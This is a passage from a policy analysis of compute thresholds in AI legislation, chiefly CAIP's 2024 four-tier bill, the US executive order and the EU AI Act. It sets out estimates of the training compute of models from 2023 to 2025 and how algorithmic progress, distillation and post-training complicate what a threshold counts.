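The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) publicly aligned itself with Gladstone's plan. On the web page presenting its model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), dated 11 March 2024, the day the plan came out, CAIP wrote that the bill corresponded to the plan's fourth line of effort, though CAIP did not agree with every suggestion. Harris and colleagues had devoted that part to a licensing agency and new rules on civil and criminal liability. CAIP's bill shared this structure, with permits, a dedicated government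 office and civil liability reform. CAIP did not mention Gladstone's thresholds on the page or suggest that it had adopted them.

### The two government thresholds

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the Commerce Department their plans for very large models, their security measures and the results of any safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) point out in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that the order did not require anyone to run the tests.

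*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order required the Commerce Department to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly, and that both numbers applied only until it did. That may be why the order gives no reason for either number. Its general threshold, like FLI's, probably covered no model already on sale.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. Reaching it costs about $140,000 in chip time at the earlier prices, which a university laboratory could afford. The threshold was probably lower because biological models are much smaller than chatbots and the White House was worried in particular about their use in designing pathogens, though the order does not say so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later US laws kept the 10^26 figure.

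The EU's AI Act, on which negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, sets its threshold at 10^25. A general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties but does not need a licence. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers who release their models openly have the same duties. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

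Under the order, compute alone determined whether a general-purpose model had reporting duties. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if it judges the model equally capable, so the exact threshold matters less. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

The Commission came closest to giving an official reason for the EU's choice when it said, in a statement cited by Smith and colleagues, that 10^25 captures GPT-4 and possibly Gemini. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The EU therefore seems to have set its threshold to include the best models on the market, whereas the White House set its threshold above them. The Commission's statement doesn't explain why a systemic risk should begin at 10^25. The duties attached to the threshold have applied since August 2025.

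Once governments had chosen numbers, other groups could cite them as precedents. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, urged the 2024 AI summit in South Korea to recognise 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a high-risk model, saying this built on the US and EU thresholds. Following precedent makes sense for anyone who wants countries to share a standard, but it adds no evidence about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

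### How much the duties explain

The table sorts the thresholds by the heaviest duty each one triggered. It places Gladstone's permission requirement at Tier 3, an inference from TIME's description.

| Drafter | Reporting or testing | Approval | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | No compute trigger | 10^26 (national), 10^27 (international) | None |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | None | 10^25 (to distribute) | None |
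| Miotti and Wasil | None | Below 10^24, no number given | 10^24 |
| Gladstone AI (examples) | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | None |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | None |

Within a single proposal, heavier duties have higher thresholds, as they would if the duties explained the spread. Gladstone raised its threshold tenfold with each heavier duty, and FLI set its threshold for international approval at ten times its threshold for national approval.

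The pattern does not hold across proposals. The two bans begin at 10^24 and 10^25, while the executive order required only a report at 10^26. FLI and Gladstone both wanted a national authority to approve training in advance, but FLI's 2023 threshold for this was a hundred times higher than Gladstone's. FLI and the White House chose the same number on the same day, but FLI used it to require a safety plan that an authority could reject, while the White House required a report that the government could read but not reject.

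Differences in duties therefore explain a factor of ten to a hundred between thresholds within one draft, but drafters who wanted the same duty still chose thresholds about that far apart. Much of that remaining gap seems to come from how large a safety margin each drafter wanted. Miotti and Wasil did not think that existing models could cause extinction, but they expected AGI soon and set their cap at about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Gladstone also wanted a wide margin. The White House, and FLI in its 2023 table, set their compute thresholds above GPT-4. Only Gladstone described a method for calculating the margin, and it declined to recommend the numbers in its own example.

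## The four-tier bill of April 2024

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 on 9 April 2024. The bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers: low, medium, high and extremely high concern. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* and quoted several of its definitions.

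### One compute threshold, not four bands

The bill describes its tiers by what a system might be able to do. A low-concern system has no capability that is likely to pose a major security risk. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring one, for instance if it turns out somewhat more powerful than its developer expected. A high-concern system already has such a capability, or is at or very near the frontier of AI development, where nobody fully understands the threats yet.

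Descriptions like these are hard to apply, so the bill gives the lower two tiers an initial test, which the agency could later change. A system is low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. It is medium-concern if the run used at least 10^24 FLOP and the system meets none of the criteria for a higher tier.

Mowshowitz reports a test score as the trigger for the high-concern tier. If a medium-concern system reaches 80% on any one of a list of benchmarks, it moves into that tier and its developer has to stop training. The list appears to be clause (ii) of the high-concern definition, so there must also be a clause (i), which Mowshowitz does not quote and which could contain a second FLOP figure. He objects to the 10^24 threshold twice and never mentions another, but this is weak evidence that there isn't one, since he would have had no reason to object to a figure he found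 reasonable.

The top tier had no numerical threshold, so the bill did not divide AI systems into four bands of FLOP, whatever clause (i) contained.

| Tier | Starting test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting a higher tier's criteria | Register a training plan, test monthly, stop at 80% on any listed benchmark |
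| High | 80% on any listed benchmark, or another criterion | Obtain permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | None (agency to define the tier within 12 months) | Deployment rules to follow within 30 months |

The medium tier could span a very wide range of compute because its upper limit was a test score. The law firm Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI, notes that no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 FLOP as of April 2024. Unless clause (i) narrowed the range, the medium tier's compute test covered everything from a $1.4 million training run to the largest one known. The bill would have distinguished a start-up's first large model from GPT-4 only through the benchmarks and the wording about the frontier.

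The starting tests also leave a gap at the lowest tier. The medium-concern test excludes models that qualify for a higher tier, but the low-concern test, as Mowshowitz quotes it, does not. A model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP that scored 85% on a listed benchmark would therefore meet both the low-concern test, because of its compute, and the high-concern test, because of its score. The agency might never learn of the score, because only developers of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP had to run the benchmarks. Such a model would become more likely every year as algorithms improved.

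### What each tier required of a developer

Below 10^24 FLOP, a developer apparently had no duties. Above it, the developer had to register a plan before training, stating who was training the system, what it was for, the most compute it would use and where the training would happen, including any cloud service. The plan also had to give the system's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz found odd, since nobody has those scores before training begins. CAIP may have wanted forecasts, since the permit rules give developers credit for showing they can forecast capabilities.

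The developer then had to test the system every month and report the results. How much these tests could catch depends on how long training lasts. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the smallest runs in the tier, at 10^24 FLOP, take 29 days on 1,000 H100s, so they would effectively get one test each, at about the time training ended. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 chips takes nearly five months, which leaves time for four tests during training.

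The bill put much heavier duties on developers of high-concern systems, who would need separate permits for the hardware, for training the system, for possessing its weights and for deploying it. Each permit would cover a particular system or set of chips, and a substantial change would require a new application. Three human officials, whom the bill calls AI Judges, would be picked at random by the agency to score each application within 60 days. A rejected applicant could appeal to a board inside the agency and then go to court.

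The officials deciding on a training permit would look at the compute budget, the safety plan and whether the applicant had a theory that predicted how the system's capabilities would develop. They could also consider the applicant's reputation. Mowshowitz liked many of these criteria but disliked the scoring, because a company could assemble expensive hardware, collect as many points as possible and still not know whether it had enough points for a permit. He would have turned more of the criteria into fixed requirements.

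The bill made it a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, to train a system after the agency had refused a permit. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny was only a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz thought this should be a felony too. He has a good case, because the 80% score determined whether a developer needed monthly tests or four permits, and a developer approaching it would have a strong motive to make the system look worse.

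The bill exempted existing systems and offered a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generation. Mowshowitz objected that a fast track should depend on what a system can do, not on its intended use. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, gave the example of a model built only to predict supply and demand. It might do this best by learning to forecast events across the whole world, and could end up with very broad abilities.

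For developers of open models, the 80% score mattered far more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone could train and release a medium-concern model after registering and testing it. A high-concern model needed a deployment permit, and by Mowshowitz's count an open release would fail five of the eight criteria, including the ability to monitor the system and shut it down. Officials also had to weigh the benefits of open development, but Mowshowitz did not see how an open release could pass. The power to stop better open models, which was Larsen's reason for the 2023 definition, therefore now depended on a score of 80% on any listed benchmark instead of 70% on MMLU.

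### Why a registration threshold can be lower

A legal duty is worth imposing on a class of models when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

p × H × r > c

Here p is the probability that a model in the class is dangerous, H is the harm a dangerous model would do, r is the share of that harm the duty would prevent, and c is the cost of the duty per model. A duty that costs less is justified at a lower probability of danger, so its compute threshold can reasonably be lower.

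Suppose a developer has rented 1,000 H100s for a run of 10^24 FLOP. If the chips sit idle for the 60 days the agency may take to decide on a permit, the wait costs $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour, about twice the cost of the run. Registering and testing might take an assumed $20,000 of staff time. If registration prevented the same share of harm as a permit, it would be justified for models about 140 times less likely to be dangerous. Registration surely prevents less, since a registered plan doesn't stop anything by itself, but if it prevented a tenth as much, it would still be justified for models about 14 times less likely to be dangerous.

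The high tier in CAIP's bill also depended on the medium tier. Some developers had to test their systems before anyone knew which ones would reach 80%, and the compute threshold determined which developers had to test. By this logic, the threshold should be below the smallest training run that could plausibly produce a high-concern system, which would put many harmless models above it. Officials would not have to decide anything about those models unless their scores approached 80%.

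The medium tier involved more than reporting, however. A developer whose model unexpectedly reached 80% had to stop training and wait for permits, and small companies would have carried that risk too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover far more companies than regulators expected. He thought that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and he guessed that the French developer Mistral was one of them. Under his more optimistic assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million. That implies a cost of about $700,000 at CAIP's threshold, or about $1 million with his suggested allowance for bugs and failed runs.

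### Why 10^24

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) gave no reason for any of the thresholds in its announcement of the bill, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or on the web page that presented it, *Model Legislation* (2024). Both link to a section-by-section explainer, and CAIP offered to meet interested people and explain its reasoning. Mowshowitz reports no reason either, though he remarks that this threshold keeps appearing in such drafts. The explanations below are therefore inferences.

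CAIP may have set the threshold just above Llama 2 70B. The threshold of 10^24 FLOP is 19% higher than the 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP used to train that model. In 2023, Larsen had placed the MMLU threshold just above the same model's score. The compute threshold also exempted most of the large open models that already existed. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2024. Almost half had downloadable weights, and most of those were between 10^23 and 10^24.

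The match could also be a coincidence. A drafter who rounds to the nearest power of ten will get 10^24 from any figure between about 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24, so other reasoning could have led to the same threshold. And Larsen had wanted a threshold at which the government could refuse permission, but a developer who crossed 10^24 under the 2024 bill did not need permission.

CAIP might instead have borrowed 10^24 from another proposal. Miotti and Wasil had used it for their proposed ban, and Gladstone had used it as an example threshold for its third tier. On the page it put up in March, CAIP presented its bill as matching part of Gladstone's plan, though the April version no longer mentioned the plan. But both proposals attached much heavier duties to 10^24 than CAIP's bill did, so CAIP would have been copying the number without the reason for it. CAIP was also already offering its bill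 on the day Gladstone's plan came out, so it had probably written most of the text before then.

The structure of the bill suggests a third explanation. If the threshold's purpose was to make developers test their models before they reached 80%, it should depend on how much compute a model needs to reach that score. If MMLU was on the list of benchmarks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 give a range for that amount. GPT-3.5 had scored about 70% with roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 had scored well above 80% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. With the methods of 2022 and early 2023, then, a model would have needed between 2.5 and 21 times CAIP's threshold to reach 80%. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, they close a 2.5-fold gap in one year and a 21-fold gap in a little over three.

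CAIP published the bill more than a year after GPT-4's release. By this calculation, 10^24 was a sensible place to begin testing in 2024, though it might well have become too high within a couple of years. Nothing indicates that CAIP did this calculation, so it is better used to defend the number than to explain how CAIP chose it. A list of harder benchmarks would also have justified a higher threshold.

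### What a "final training run" leaves out

The 10^24 test counts only the FLOP used in a system's "final training run", so it excludes pilot runs and failed runs. If the phrase means the main run, the test also excludes later work such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). On that reading, a model whose main run used 9 × 10^23 FLOP would stay in the low tier even if later work made up 20% of its total compute, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, and brought the total to 1.1 × 10^24.

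Under a literal reading, someone who downloads a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and tunes it with another 10^22 has done a final run of only 10^22. A developer could also train a model in two stages of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and count only the second. An agency would presumably reject these readings, but a developer's lawyers could use the wording to argue for them.

Heim and Koessler favoured a narrow count partly because the measured relationship between compute and performance comes from large initial runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, notes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it is much less certain how compute affects performance when it is used after the main run or while the model is in use. Adding the different kinds together gives a total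 whose meaning is unclear. But leaving out the later compute treats it as having no effect on performance, which is certainly wrong.

Later bills have mostly counted more compute toward their thresholds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), California's 2025 law includes compute from fine-tuning and other modifications, while New York's RAISE Act also covers some smaller models distilled from large ones. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, adds the compute from the original run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, which closes the loophole for people who tune someone else's model.

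With a threshold as low as 10^24, the broader count might have required anyone who tuned a large open model to register, because the compute used to train the original model would have counted toward their total. This would have included the hobbyists whose interests critics had raised in 2023. CAIP's wording spared them, whether or not CAIP intended this. The omission mattered less in the high tier, where a developer who substantially changed a system needed a new permit regardless of how much compute the change took.

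### Mowshowitz's case for a higher number

Mowshowitz called the bill serious and thoughtful and agreed with most of its core ideas. He objected to the 10^24 threshold because it imposed costs too early. He expected that effective safety rules might eventually have to be expensive, but he thought that going too far too fast would backfire. He objected less to SB 1047, the California bill whose compute threshold was 100 times higher. In *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, he stressed that developers had no obligations for a model below 10^26 FLOP unless it was expected to match the best systems of 2024.

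The best reply to him is his own earlier suggestion. When he reviewed Gladstone's plan, he proposed raising its second tier, where developers only had to test their models, to 10^24. CAIP's medium tier started at the same number and also consisted mainly of testing. He had considered 10^24 too low in Gladstone's plan because developers would have needed approval at that level, but CAIP's bill gave them a lighter duty there. The remaining disagreement is about registration and the rule that training must stop at 80%.

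The procedure for changing the thresholds strengthens his objection. The agency had to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate, but the bill did not require it to relax any that had become unnecessary. Mowshowitz wanted the review to work in both directions. If the agency made a definition stricter, a court could weaken or overturn the change only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its powers. One commenter on *RTFB* called the rulemaking section a one-way ratchet, since the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but had to produce findings before making them easier to get.

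Once Congress has struck down a rule, federal law prevents the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. Another clause in CAIP's bill counted a new rule as different if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20%. Cutting a compute threshold by 20% offsets only about three months of algorithmic progress at the nine-month doubling rate, and CAIP's own tiers allowed for differences many times larger. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, singled out these provisions as an attempt to avoid any check by Congress or the courts. Mowshowitz rejected most of Chilson's criticism but agreed that the 20% clause should go.

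A developer could therefore not count on the duty at 10^24 FLOP staying light, or on the threshold staying at 10^24. By the bill's logic, the threshold should move mainly downwards if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous system needs, and an agency that is slow to lower it leaves dangerous systems uncovered. But if models at 10^24 FLOP passed their monthly tests for several years without coming close to 80%, the agency should be able to raise the threshold as easily as it could have lowered it.

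### The top tier without a definition

CAIP gave the agency 12 months from the bill's passage to define an extremely high-concern system and 30 months to write the rules for deploying one. In writing those rules, officials were to consider whether the system's architecture was fundamentally safe and whether mathematical proofs showed that the system was robustly aligned. They were also to consider whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, and whether it was unable to replicate by itself or to speed up science enough to threaten national security.

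Mowshowitz answered no to every question, with a small allowance for future research on proofs. He pointed out that a system lacking all the dangerous abilities would not belong in the tier. He read the tier as a ban for the foreseeable future and supported having one. But he objected that CAIP had not specified where the tier would begin, since the agency could then set the threshold far too high or far too low. He asked the drafters for at least a provisional definition, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar gaps in their own safety policies.

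The delay was long by the standards of the field. At 4.2-fold growth a year, the compute used for the largest training runs would increase about 36-fold in the 30 months before the deployment rules were due. Starting from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would reach 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

In the bill's defence, it would still have regulated frontier systems in the meantime. All of them already counted as high-concern and needed permits, which the agency could refuse, and the President could suspend permits or halt training in an emergency. After a year of applications and test results, officials would also have known far more about where to begin a ban than CAIP did in April 2024. FLI had set its own top level at 10^27 FLOP without giving a reason.

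This explains why any early number should have been temporary, but not why the bill had none. Congress would have been voting for something close to a ban without knowing which systems it covered, and the courts could not easily have loosened the agency's definition later. CAIP had already solved the same problem at the bottom of its scale by setting a threshold of 10^24 that applied only "initially", until the agency replaced it.

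## Where the training runs of 2024 and 2025 fell

Nine days after the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its bill, Meta released two Llama 3 models that fell on either side of the 10^24 FLOP threshold. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6.3 × 10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Under the bill, Meta could have trained the smaller model without telling anyone, but it would have had to register the larger one and test it every month.

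Llama 3 70B used seven and a half times as much training compute as its predecessor, Llama 2 70B, which came out in July 2023. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which used 38 times the bill's threshold and which anyone could download. If CAIP chose 10^24 because it was just above the compute used to train the best open model, that reason stopped applying nine days after the bill came out, when Meta released Llama 3 70B.

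### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. It disclosed 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters count:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the training run above the EU's threshold.

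DeepSeek also reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Dividing the compute by those hours gives 3.3 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, about a third of the chip's top speed, which is normal utilisation. So the two methods give consistent results, although DeepSeek supplied the inputs for both. At $2 an hour, the chip time comes to $5.6 million.

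### Models on either side of each threshold

In the table, "reported" means the developer published the total, and "calculated" means the total follows from the model's disclosed parameter and token counts. Epoch AI made the estimates.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | Calculated | None |
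| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated | 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Calculated | 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Calculated | 10^24 |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Reported | 10^25, barely |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated from hardware and training time | 10^25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Estimated from test scores | 10^25 |
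| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Calculated | 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Estimated from test scores | 10^25, possibly 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Estimated, speculative | 10^25, possibly 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimated from hardware and company statements | 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Estimated from hardware and company statements | 10^26 |
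| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Unknown |

No model is known to have passed 10^27. At the growth rate CAIP cited in 2023, the largest training runs would have reached that level by the end of 2025, but the largest known one was about half that size.

The table's placement of Grok 4 between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP is fairly secure. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train it, at a cost of $490 million. At 40% utilisation, those hours deliver 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is somewhat less than the table's estimate but still within that range. The estimate of hours relies on public statements by xAI that are often vague, but it would have to be at least 3.5 times too high for Grok 4 to fall below 10^26.

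GPT-4.5 is much harder to place. The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP comes from its test scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost for the main training run, which would pay for 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the prices used earlier. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that OpenAI was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several computing clusters, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. Ten times GPT-4's estimated compute is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, though he may have been including gains from better algorithms. Two of these three clues put GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP, but they don't settle whether a law with that threshold would have covered it.

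### Working backwards from test scores

When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its scores on several tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates.

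It tested the method on models whose compute was already known. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Llama 3 70B came out at 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24, and Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out at 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.9 × 10^24. Both estimates were above the EU's threshold, but the true values were below it.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but it rated only nine of the figures as high-precision. It gave no figure for eight of the models, which it included because they perform at least as well as models trained with that much compute and their developers own enough chips. It found another 22 models that were probably below 10^25 FLOP but that it could not confidently rule out. The number of models subject to the EU's threshold at that point was therefore very uncertain.

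### How many models had passed each threshold

| Threshold | Models known or thought to have passed it | Median projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2 in 2017, 5 by 2020, 32 by 2022, 221 by October 2024, at least 324 by May 2025 | Not given here |
| 10^25 | 1 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 33 by mid-2025 | Not given here |
| 10^26 | 1 in February 2025 (Grok 3) | 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028, 235 by 2030 |
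| 10^27 | None | Over 100 by 2030 |

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists 221 models above 10^23 FLOP as of October 2024, including 94 whose compute was unconfirmed. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The EU had settled on that threshold only in December 2023.

The projections come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which estimates the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below the largest one as they were in the past, and counts how many exceed each threshold. The median case assumes that the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and puts 235 models above 10^26 in 2030. The number would be 61 with less investment and fewer developers near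 the frontier, and 528 with much more of both.

These totals depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts each new main training run once, however many versions the developer later builds on it. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated every released version as a separate model would cover far more of them. The projections include only publicly known models that are notable, for instance because many people use or cite them. For thresholds far below the compute used to train the leading models, the full number could easily be four times higher.

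The projections, made in May 2025, may be a little high. They assume that several developers a year will train models close to the largest size, but GPT-5's release that August showed that a leading developer might choose not to.

### When 10^24 became ordinary

Epoch AI has tracked models above 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP but not above 10^24, the threshold in CAIP's bill. In mid-2025, about ten times as many models were above 10^23 as above 10^25. If the number falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a rough guess is that 100 models had passed 10^24. An agency could register that many over a few years without much trouble, which supports CAIP's choice to ask for registration at that level instead of a permit.

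CAIP's threshold was not far below the compute used to train a recent leading model, GPT-3.5, which had used only about two and a half times as much. Seventeen months after ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, Meta was giving away a model trained with more than twice GPT-3.5's compute, along with one that came within 30% of the threshold and was small enough to run on a good laptop. By July 2025 the largest known training run had used 500 times as much compute as CAIP's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that produces a 500-fold increase in just under four years.

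Higher thresholds may become outdated in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest when it was written. If the largest model then was Grok 4, the 2030 models would use 5 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 500 times the Future of Life Institute's top threshold from 2023, 10^27 FLOP, which would then be as far below the leading models as CAIP's lowest threshold was in 2025.

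### Better algorithms

As training runs grow, more and more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold. Better algorithms also make the models below it more capable. The same threshold can therefore be too low to exempt ordinary models and too high to cover all the capable ones.

Epoch AI reports estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year and considers the pace poorly determined. The nine-month doubling time cited earlier equals about 2.5-fold a year. The table applies each rate to CAIP's threshold over the two and a half years from April 2024 to October 2026, using the same chip prices as before.

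| Gain per year | Compute needed halves every | Threshold with the same effect as 10^24 in April 2024 | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 14 months | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP | $320,000 |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 |
| 5.3-fold | 5 months | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | $22,000 |

An agency that wanted its threshold to keep matching the same level of capability would have to choose one of these rates. If it chose the lowest and the highest was correct, its threshold would be about 15 times too high after two and a half years. If it chose the highest and the lowest was correct, it would be demanding paperwork from people who had spent $22,000 on chips and whose models were much weaker than those the threshold was meant to catch.

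Some of the gain comes from new designs. DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model from May 2024, used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly CAIP's threshold. Epoch AI's estimate of its compute based on its test scores was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so it performed like a model of the period trained with several times the compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Griffin saves some computation by attending to only part of the preceding text.

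The effect of these savings on a threshold depends on why the drafter chose it. A drafter who wants to cover the leading models can ignore algorithmic progress to some extent, since the leading developers use the better methods too and keep training larger models. A drafter who believes that a certain level of ability is dangerous has to account for that progress, because the same ability takes less compute to reach over time, whether or not the leaders move on. Larsen's argument in 2023 was mostly about dangerous ability, and so was the case for CAIP's power to revise the number.

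### Distillation and the problem of what to count

Distillation makes a small model's training compute ambiguous. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write 2 trillion tokens of text and trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on the result. There are three defensible totals:

- Training the small model takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of CAIP's threshold.
- Writing the text takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this brings the total to 1.7 × 10^24, which is above CAIP's threshold.
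- Adding the compute that Meta used to train the large model brings the total to 4.0 × 10^25, which is above the EU's.

The same small model could therefore fall into any of three bands. Epoch AI asks whether a model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data, but does not answer. CAIP's wording, which counted only the "final training run", would have produced the lowest total.

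Counting the large model's training compute toward the small model's total would close off an easy way to avoid the threshold. But many developers of small models use at least some text that a large model wrote, and some do so without knowing it, because such text is now common on the internet. A rule that counted all of the large model's compute would put a student's project in the same tier as the model that wrote its training data. A drafter could limit the rule to models that learned mainly from another model's outputs, but a regulator would then have to examine training data, which a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

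### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning caused a similar shift within a single developer's work. Developers call a model's main training run pre-training and everything after it post-training, which had typically taken only about 1% of the compute. Around September 2024, according to Epoch AI, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training by rewarding models for reasoning through problems step by step. This produced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

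Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. At the earlier prices, the total falls from about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26. The tenfold estimate comes from limited data and varies with the test.

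Counting all of the compute does not solve this, because the new total really is lower, but it does matter as post-training grows. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training within eight months, so the growth has to slow once post-training makes up most of the total. As developers scaled up post-training, these models' total compute would rise again, and a bill that counts only the main run would miss a growing share of it.

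Thresholds on training compute don't count the compute a reasoning model uses after its release to give better answers. In a January working draft, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that most laws on advanced AI assume that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new abilities, and that these laws would lose their effectiveness if developers found other sources. In his view, the EU would have to interpret "cumulative" training compute quite broadly to include what makes reasoning models capable. Compute spent on answering also kept Epoch AI from inferring the training compute of o1 or o3 from their scores, because it accounted for an unknown part of each score.

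Caputo also thought that pre-training might be reaching its limits, since leading companies had reportedly been disappointed with their latest large runs and the supply of good text was limited. That part of his argument looks weaker. Within weeks of his draft, xAI released Grok 3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 FLOP. By his own figures, the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text and leading models were using around 15 trillion, leaving room for much more growth. But he was right that the most capable model would not always be the one with the most training compute.

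### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Each earlier generation of GPT models had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

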